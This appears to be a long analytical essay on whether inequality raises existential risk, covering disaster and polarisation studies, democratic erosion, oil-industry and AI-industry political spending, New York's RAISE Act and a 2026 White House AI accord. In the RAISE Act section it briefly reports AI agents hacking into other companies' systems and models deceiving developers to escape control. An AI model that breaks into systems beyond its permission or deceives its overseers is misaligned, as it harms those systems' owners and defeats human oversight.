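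Other studies also have difficulty separating the effect of inequality from the effects of related conditions. *Earthquake fatalities* reports that low income and inequality both increase the number of deaths, after allowing for an earthquake's magnitude, depth and distance from cities. The suggested reason is that divided societies fail to act together to pass or enforce building codes. In *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Costa (2012) notes that earlier research had linked fewer deaths to higher income, lower inequality, less corruption and more democracy. Countries that have one of these usually have the others.

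Critics can therefore argue that poverty or bad institutions cause the deaths, rather than inequality. Whether they are right depends on how these factors affect one another. If inequality lets property developers control the planning office, which then ignores the building code, inequality kills through bad institutions. A statistician who holds institutions constant will then hide a real effect. But if a corrupt state produces both inequality and unsafe buildings, holding institutions constant is correct, and inequality has no effect of its own. A single comparison of countries cannot show which explanation is right. Disasters can also widen inequality by destroying poor people's homes, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

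The disasters Kahn studied were also local, so unaffected countries could send rescuers and money. A catastrophe that struck every country at once would be a different test of resilience, because no unaffected country would be left to help. Schmidt and Juijn partly concede this when they call resilience to ordinary disasters only "somewhat indicative".

### Polarisation and conflict

Adam Bonica and colleagues compared income inequality in the United States with the political distance between the parties in the House of Representatives. In *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?* (2013), which Schmidt and Juijn cite, they found a correlation as high as 0.95 for some periods (1 is a perfect correlation).

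This is weaker evidence than it looks. Both series rose for decades, and any two things that rise steadily over the same period will be highly correlated, as inequality would be with the number of Americans who own a computer. Forty years of data from one country are closer to one independent observation than to forty. Causation may also run the other way, since a deadlocked Congress passes few laws, including laws that would reduce inequality. Bonica and his colleagues give this as part of their answer to the question in their title. Schmidt and Juijn accept that reverse causation or a third factor probably explains at least part of the correlation, and claim only that there is a non-negligible chance that inequality is a cause.

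The link between income inequality and polarization looks even weaker in other countries. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2022), by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, measures how much more people liked their own party than its rivals in 12 rich countries over four decades. It reports that this gap grew in six countries and shrank in six, including Sweden, where income inequality rose considerably over the same period.

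To link polarisation to violence, Schmidt and Juijn rely on a review by Joan Esteban and Gerald Schneider, who found that polarisation raises the risk of conflict within and between states. But polarisation in this literature often means division into a few large, internally similar groups, which can increase while inequality falls. For example, suppose ten people earn $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $10 an hour. If the lower five move to $3 and the upper five move to $8, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.30 to 0.23, even though the ten people are now divided into two distinct income groups.

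The evidence on inequality and civil war is divided. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin studied 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and found that poverty had a large effect but income inequality had no significant effect. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch replied that researchers had measured the wrong kind of inequality. They found that ethnic groups much richer or poorer than the national average were more likely to be involved in civil war. This links conflict to inequality between ethnic groups, on which a country's billionaires may have little effect.

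*The structural-demographic theory revisited* tested Turchin's theory of competing elites on recent American data and found no evidence that a surplus of would-be leaders had predicted unrest. It also found that rising inequality explained most of the increase in the theory's index of political stress, but this doesn't show that the index predicts unrest.

For existential risk, the most worrying conflict is a war between nuclear powers. Research on civil wars, most of them in poor countries, is of little help in understanding such a war. Schmidt and Juijn's argument depends on income inequality making the government of a country such as the United States more willing to risk war or join an arms race, but they offer only indirect evidence for this. They suggest that inequality helps populists win office and that populists cooperate less with other countries, citing a preliminary analysis in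 which more unequal American states were more likely to vote for Donald Trump.

### The erosion of democracy

Jehn (2026), who researches food security and nuclear winter, makes a bolder claim in the preprint *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, which describes two pathways. He argues that inequality destroys trust and information sharing, which makes collective action harder under any form of government, and that it damages democracies, which he considers the best hope of surviving future hazards. The first pathway overlaps with Schmidt and Juijn's argument and has the same problems. The second holds only if inequality undermines democracy and democracies are safer.

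The best-known evidence linking income inequality to democratic erosion is *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, by Rau and Stokes (2024). Erosion here means that an elected leader gradually removes the limits on his or her own power, for example by attacking judges and journalists. Rau and Stokes compared many democracies statistically and found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of where and when this happens. Stokes wrote in Project Syndicate that the result holds for both income and wealth. Sweden, which is more equal than 87% of democracies, had about a 4% risk of erosion in 2017. National income had a smaller effect than inequality, and the age of a democracy and the strength of its institutions had no discernible effect.

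This answers part of the objection about poverty and institutions, at least for democratic erosion. Rau and Stokes also consider reverse causation unlikely. In a paper for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation, Stokes offers a mechanism in which people left behind by economic change stop believing that established parties care about them, and nationalist politicians win them over.

The result is still a correlation. Stokes counts only about two dozen countries with some form of erosion, which makes it hard to separate the effects of inequality from those of immigration, new media or a financial crisis. Hungary, a standard example of erosion, does not fit the pattern well. Its income Gini was about 0.24 in 2010, when Viktor Orbán returned to power, compared with roughly 0.30 for the European Union, according to Eurostat. One exception does not refute a claim about probabilities,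 but it shows that low inequality is not enough to protect a democracy.

Other researchers are less confident than Rau and Stokes. Schechtl (2025) calls the research on inequality and democratic erosion inconclusive, partly because most studies compare whole countries and measure income rather than wealth. In *Inequality, income, and democracy in perspective*, Caeiro, Gisselquist and Puzon (2025) describe the findings on how economic development and inequality relate to the emergence of democracy as mixed. They examine Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that democracy is most likely to emerge at middling levels of inequality, because ordinary people in very equal autocracies have little to gain from a revolt and the rich in very unequal ones have too much to lose by giving way. This does not contradict Rau and Stokes, because it concerns how democracies emerge rather than whether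 they last.

As evidence that democracies are safer, Jehn cites their much lower death tolls in disasters, especially where inequality is low, and says that they appear to invest most in preventing global catastrophes. The Effective Altruism Forum post *democratic resilience* adds that several democracies cover global hazards in their official risk assessments. But a risk assessment is only a plan, and democracies also create dangers. The United States built the first nuclear weapons, and many of the leading AI developers are American. Even so, a less democratic United States with the same weapons and laboratories would probably be more dangerous, since fewer people could stop a reckless president, though disaster statistics from 73 countries cannot show by how much.

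Jehn concludes in a preprint that redistribution is "necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes". This is too strong even if both pathways are real, because a very unequal world might still avoid those catastrophes with a good vaccine, a treaty or luck.

### Growth and the gap between countries

Economic growth is the only mechanism whose direction Schmidt and Juijn leave open. They first ask whether equality slows growth. Studies published between 1994 and 2014 were about evenly split. In the one they trust most, written for the OECD in 2014, Federico Cingano found that each one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100, went with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. The gap that mattered was between the poorest 40% and everyone else. He found no harm to growth when the very rich pulled further ahead, so his result doesn't support a campaign against billionaires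 in particular.

If equality speeds up growth, it may also increase the risk of catastrophe, because faster growth can bring new weapons or AI systems sooner and leave less time to make them safe. Growth can also spread to poorer countries and let more of them afford nuclear technology. But growth may also reduce the danger, since rich societies can pay for vaccines and clean energy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, building on a model by the economist Charles Jones, argues that people spend proportionally more on safety as they get richer. A growing economy also makes cooperation easier because people can gain without taking from each other.

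Schmidt and Juijn reply that growth is too crude a measure to settle the matter. A new cold war between the United States and China, for example, would probably slow growth while speeding up weapons development. They also suspect that a more equal society would grow in a less dangerous way, with lower emissions and more cooperation. Their point about growth as a measure is convincing, but their claim about more equal societies assumes much of what they are trying to prove.

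Another objection concerns inequality between countries. From about 1990 to 2020 the world's incomes became more equal, mainly because China and later India grew fast, yet few people who study existential risk think this made the world safer. Whether global inequality is rising, as Jehn says, depends on the measure. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Income Inequality by 2050* (2025) projects that global income inequality will stay close to its 2023 level, as growth in poorer countries offsets widening gaps within countries. But *Emergent poverty traps and inequality at multiple levels impedes social mobility* (2024) cites estimates that inequality between countries has begun to rise for the first time in a generation.

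Schmidt and Juijn can answer that their argument concerns trust and institutions within a country, which a smaller gap between China and France would not affect. Technology also changed a great deal after 1990 and may have added more danger than greater equality removed. But Schmidt and Juijn accept that gaps between countries may matter too, since poorer states may refuse to help richer ones protect future generations. Jones wants researchers to make global justice much more central to their work on catastrophe. Reducing global inequality can conflict with reducing inequality within countries, because letting low-skilled workers migrate to rich countries can reduce the first while increasing the second in the countries that receive them.

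### How large the effect could be

None of these studies estimates how much inequality adds to existential risk. An illustration with invented inputs shows what such an estimate would need. Suppose that total existential risk this century is 10%, that a third of it runs through failures of cooperation, and that inequality accounts for 5% of those failures. Inequality's share is then

0.10 × 1/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0017,

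or about 0.17 percentage points. Removing all inequality would reduce the total from 10% to about 9.83%. Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the answer.

| Total risk | Share through failed cooperation | Share of those failures due to inequality | Inequality's contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One third | 5% | 0.17 |
| 1% | One third | 5% | 0.017 |
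| 20% | One third | 5% | 0.33 |
| 10% | One tenth | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | Two thirds | 5% | 0.33 |
| 10% | One third | 1% | 0.03 |
| 10% | One third | 20% | 0.67 |
| 1% | One tenth | 1% | 0.001 |
| 20% | Two thirds | 20% | 2.7 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 2,000, and the evidence does not clearly rule out either. The third input is probably the hardest to estimate, because it is the share of failures that would not have happened in a more equal society, and nearly all the evidence is correlational.

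The calculation also leaves out growth. If greater equality made economies grow faster, and this brought dangerous technologies forward and raised total risk from 10% to 10.2%, the increase would more than cancel the 0.17-point benefit. If faster growth instead made the world safer, the benefit would be larger than the table shows.

No government will remove all inequality. If every relevant country cut it by a tenth, and the effect were proportional, total risk would fall by about 0.017 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, that reduction would still prevent about 1.4 million deaths in expectation (0.017% of 8.2 billion people).

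But even if inequality is a risk factor, reducing it could be a poor priority for someone whose only aim is to prevent extinction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this cut in inequality cost $100 billion, and that a $1 billion programme to detect new pathogens reduced existential risk by 0.01 points. The programme would reduce risk about sixty times as much per dollar. It would probably also be easier to enact, since it would not require dozens of governments to pass contested tax changes.

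Governments have other reasons to redistribute, however. Schmidt and Juijn cite research by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers in which doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whether the household starts out poor or rich. An extra $10,000 therefore raises life satisfaction in a household on $10,000 as much as an extra $80,000 does in one on $80,000. If that is right, governments could favour redistribution for its effect on life satisfaction alone, and any reduction in existential risk would be an additional benefit.

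## Oil companies, AI companies and the laws that govern them

In Schmidt and Juijn's account, elite capture is one way inequality could make a catastrophe more likely. It is hard to observe because companies seldom admit to weakening laws. The oil industry is a good case to study because it has left about fifty years of memos, scientific papers, advertisements and lobbying accounts. The record for AI is much shorter, since frontier AI developers and their investors began to spend heavily on American elections only in 2025.

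### What Exxon's scientists projected

Kemp's accusation that fossil fuel companies discovered the harm and hid it rests largely on Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. In 2015 journalists found memos showing that the company had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. They found 16 projections of global temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by Exxon's researchers. They digitised the graphs and compared them with the temperatures that followed.

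Between 63% and 83% of the projections matched the observed warming, depending on the method of comparison. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Supran and his colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is roughly

skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|.

A perfect forecast scores 100% and a forecast of no warming scores 0%. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and the forecast was 0.25°C, the score would be 75%. Exxon's scientists averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) added in a conference summary that Exxon's scientists had correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and accurately predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable.

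The company's public statements were very different. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that the earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. Supran and Oreskes had already compared the company's private and public statements in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017). About 80% of the internal documents that took a position on the cause of climate change accepted that it was real and human-made. Only 12% of the company's paid editorials in the *New York Times* accepted this, and 81% expressed doubt. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating uncertainties and "feigning ignorance" about when warming would be measurable. ExxonMobil has consistently denied misleading the public.

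Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has also paid for journalism about Exxon. That is a reason to check their work, and anyone can, because the documents are public. A more serious qualification is that the science was never secret. Exxon's researchers published much of it in journals, some of the 16 projections came from outside models, and in 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. The US government therefore knew roughly what Exxon knew. Exxon mainly kept the public from knowing that its own scientists agreed with this science.

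### How much delay the oil lobby caused

In *The Climate Lobby* (2018), the sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel producers, electricity companies and transport companies together outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one.

The best attempt to measure the effect of lobbying, rather than the amount spent on it, concerns a single bill, Waxman-Markey, which would have capped American emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but died in the Senate. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices and prediction-market odds to estimate what each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill, then matched these estimates to what each company spent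 on lobbying. They concluded that lobbying by both sides combined cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. That is a large effect, but by their estimate the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing even without any lobbying.

The bill's failure also made less difference at first than its supporters feared. The bill aimed to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. American emissions were about 17% below that level in 2021 anyway, partly because cheap gas had replaced coal and partly because the economy had not fully recovered from the pandemic. The bill's later targets, which rose to an 83% cut by 2050, would have been much harder to meet by luck.

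Voters caused some of the delay. In 2016 Washington state voters rejected a carbon tax by 59% to 41%, although oil companies hardly campaigned against it. Two years later oil companies spent about $30 million fighting a different carbon charge, which lost by a slightly smaller margin. The proposals differed, and many environmentalists opposed the first one, so the comparison does not show that the spending had no effect. But a carbon tax raises petrol prices, and voters can oppose that even without an industry campaign. A defender of Kemp could reply that years of misleading advertising had shaped what voters believed about the benefits. This is plausible, so nobody can neatly divide the blame between companies and voters.

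Much of climate change has causes outside American politics. China emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide, and state-owned companies produce more than half of the world's oil and gas. If Exxon had told the truth about climate change in 1980, the United States might have acted some years earlier, and its example might have moved other countries. It is much less likely that the Chinese government would have built fewer coal plants in the 2000s. Oil companies probably delayed American climate law by years, but no one knows how much warming the delay added.

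### The AI super PACs

Supporters of the AI industry borrowed their methods from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules and reward allies in both parties. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate.

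Leading the Future followed in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, president of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also large donors.

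A rival network, Public First, started a few months later and supports stricter rules. One of its donors, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. He runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Stan cites an independent tracker that found $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' figures probably include spending that the tracker leaves out, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

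The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future had named Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, as its first target. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and he came second.

The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so the race doesn't clearly show what industry money can do. Leading the Future kept one author of an AI law out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted regulation. The network also lost support as a result of its victory. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

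### The November results

Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom at least 41 (85%) won. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future's higher success rate may partly reflect how many of its candidates held safe seats. Sledge found that just before the election only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

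Fairshake's win rate is misleading. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) calculates that the candidates it backed won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham (NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million). She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

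Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI through SpaceX, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of this went to help Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. A tax on large fortunes might limit such spending, though it would not affect corporate lobbying budgets.

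The money was not necessarily wasted. Republicans did badly across the country, so many of these candidates might have lost by more without help. Donors also want access to politicians. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices for a meeting. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group said the visitors were donors. But access does not guarantee agreement. Byron Donalds, for example, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, later supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

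The network may not need many allies in Congress. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to block a bill, while supporters need 60, a majority of the House and the president's signature. Spending to block a law is generally more effective than spending to pass one. The 60-vote requirement also helped the opponents of Waxman-Markey.

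### New York's RAISE Act from draft to law

The terms of a law are often settled after most voters have stopped paying attention. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a useful example of this because every version is public.

Its sponsors, Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced it in March 2025. The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. It barred them from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. If a developer had arranged its subsidiaries to escape penalties, a court could override limited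 liability by ignoring the company structure and making all of them pay.

The bill that both houses passed in June 2025 no longer included the audit, the protection for employees or the clause on subsidiaries, but it still banned unreasonably risky releases. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's AI safety law, SB 53, sources told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsors negotiated some additions, and she signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*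 (2026).

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
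| Highest fine, first violation | 5% of training cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine, later violations | 15% of training cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Supervisor | Attorney general | Attorney general and homeland security division | New state office, with the attorney general |

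Under the original bill, a developer that had spent $1 billion on training would have risked a first fine of $50 million. It now risks $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" company under the law.

The definition of a reportable incident also changed, and this may matter more. The version that passed in June required a developer to report a model that acted on its own in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody got hurt. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) counts most incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies'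 systems. Developers might not have to report a similar break-in in New York if it injured nobody, so the regulator could miss near misses, which are its most useful warnings of a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

The final text of New York's law is stronger than the earlier versions in some ways. Large developers must send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can fine them for breaking it. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50, though this is still a tiny fraction of the toll of a global catastrophe. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that a similar law in Illinois requires the independent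 audits that New York dropped. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

The industry seems to have been at least partly responsible for weakening New York's bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists negotiated the changes that brought the bill closer to California's, arguing that companies needed uniform rules. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also links the changes to industry pressure. The argument for uniformity is reasonable, and a governor with no interest in donors might have accepted it. But California had itself made significant changes to its law, SB 53, at the wish of powerful AI developers, according to City & State (2025). Companies that had helped shape one state's law could then ask another state to copy it. This is the best evidence of elite capture in the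 short history of AI law, although the New York law still binds the companies that lobbied over it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Federal law still has no equivalent of the RAISE Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives instead signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

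Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

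The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". It is not a statute or a contract, and it carries no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner and agree with that examiner on what to examine. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the document leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law.

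Parts of it may be indirectly enforceable in two ways. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit would risk legal action. The RAISE Act is more direct because it lets New York fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. If a company copied the four promises into its framework, they would become binding in New York from January 2027. But the company could leave them vague, and the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million.

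### Whether money decides policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure how often wealthy people get their way, which a handful of bills cannot show. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change.

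In a statistical model that included all three groups, the estimated influence on policy was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for the average citizen. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people supported and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

Gilens and Page's study is weaker evidence than its coefficients suggest for the claim, reported by journalists, that the United States was an oligarchy. Affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, which makes it hard to determine with any model whose wishes the government followed. Omar Bashir, in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), showed that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income Americans by a wide margin. Alexander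 Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%, a difference of about eleven policies.

Gilens and Page reasonably reply that getting what you want is different from having influence. If ordinary citizens succeed only when the affluent happen to agree with them, they are lucky rather than influential. But the critics' count is evidence against this argument, because middle-income citizens got their way in nearly half of their disagreements with the affluent.

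The study also has less to do with billionaires than its fame implies. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which two experienced schoolteachers could earn together in some states. The sample is too small to include many people with great fortunes, and the data end before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in 2010 made super PACs possible. Another limitation that matters for AI is that pollsters ask whether people favour a law, but not about details such as whether the maximum fine should be $10 million or $1 million, or whether a developer should report a break-in that injured nobody.

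Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that companies usually win on technical questions that the public ignores, and lose much of this advantage once voters care. This fits the events of 2025 and 2026 quite well. The AI industry did well in private negotiations over the text of the RAISE Act, and badly in November, when data centres had become an election issue.

### Companies that want rules, and donors who disagree

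AI companies have also supported some binding laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California's governor signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the rewritten RAISE Act while asking Congress for a national law.

A company's public support for regulation can be weak evidence that it wants to be regulated. ExxonMobil said for years that it favoured a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace published a secret recording in which one of the company's lobbyists called this a good talking point and said that such a tax would never happen. The company's chief executive disowned the remarks. Anthropic gave stronger evidence of sincerity in California by endorsing a particular bill, SB 53, while it could still fail. But the bill mostly required things that the leading developers already claimed to do, so it placed little extra burden on them. Rules can also help established firms if smaller rivals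 find them harder to follow, although the $500 million revenue threshold in New York largely removes that advantage.

The conflict between donors is harder to dismiss. In Brulle's figures for climate lobbying, one side had about ten times as much money as the other, but in the AI elections of 2026, the side that wanted stricter rules had slightly more. Politicians who support regulation may face millions of dollars in spending against them by Leading the Future, but they can now also hope for millions in support from Public First. Some of them won, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws and entered Congress with Public First's help.

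Competition between donors does not give the public control, however. As NDTV Profit notes, both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. They disagree about audits and state laws, but neither is likely to fund a candidate who wants to stop the development of more capable models. Voters may therefore get a narrower range of candidates than they would choose for themselves.

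### How far the comparison with oil goes

Much of the harm that oil and AI companies cause falls on other people, and an AI developer whose model helped someone make a pathogen could pay for only a small part of the damage. Regulators of both industries also depend on experts whom the companies employ. This problem is worse for AI because only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas academics could build climate models as good as Exxon's. Outsiders can also test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them.

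The comparison fails on candour, because Exxon's executives cast doubt on the danger even though its scientists accepted that it was real, while many leaders of AI companies have warned in public that their products could cause human extinction. These leaders may be wrong, or may exaggerate to make their products sound powerful, but they are not hiding the possibility. If Kemp's charge is that companies cover up the risk, it fits oil in the 1990s much better than AI today, at least for the largest dangers. Developers could still conceal particular test results or accidents, so New York's narrower definition of an incident matters.

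Voters also have less reason to oppose AI laws than climate laws. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel, which most people buy every week, while an audit of an AI developer costs them almost nothing noticeable. Public resistance to climate laws helped the oil industry fight them, but the public has so far been against AI companies. Strict AI laws should therefore be easier to pass, unless people come to depend on AI for their income or the issue drops out of the news.

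Delay also has different consequences for climate change and AI. The planet warms by about 0.2°C a decade, so a country that acts ten years late has made the problem worse but can still limit it. If forecasts of an AI catastrophe are right, a law passed after the first one may come too late to help. Climate scientists could also test their forecasts against measured temperatures. No comparable record exists for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which makes it harder to know which law to write.

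## Competition among frontier AI companies

The AI laws of New York and California mostly leave each company to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Even a company that estimates the risk correctly can make a decision that is bad for society, because other people would bear most of the harm. Competition adds another problem, since a careful company may lose its market to a careless one.

### A launch that pays for the company

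Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can launch an AI model that will earn it $100 billion. The launch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion, a little less than it produces in a year. Victims could then sue the company for everything it has, but limited liability would protect its owners' other property.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the launch | $100 billion | $100 billion |
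| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected result | $90 billion gain | $900 billion loss |
| Highest risk worth taking | 10% | 0.1% |

At any risk between 0.1% and 10%, a well-informed company that cares only about profit would launch a model that society should refuse.

Ending limited liability would barely help. If the owners had another $1 trillion of private wealth and had to pay from that too, their expected loss would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion, and they would still expect to profit from the launch. Because nobody owns $100 trillion, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays while it is still able to.

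But the example leaves out the benefits to customers. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. If the same were true here, the launch would be worth about $5 trillion to society, enough to justify the 1% risk. But the company can usually delay a launch instead of cancelling it. If six more months of testing would remove most of the danger, society would lose only six months of benefits, or less if a rival offered a similar model in the meantime. The company, however, might lose the whole $100 billion to that rival.

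### When the owners would die too

A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the company's owners, and limited liability is no protection against that. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for the sake of faster growth. His answer depends on what people would pay for an extra year of life. For Americans this is about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. If using an AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion g and has a chance δ of killing everyone, it is worthwhile as long as

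δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

The rule can also be applied to an owner whose whole fortune is in the imaginary company. The launch makes this owner 10% richer. If the disaster means extinction, the launch also gives the owner a 1% chance of dying. With v at the American average of 6, the loss from that risk is 6% and the gain is 10%, so the owner launches.

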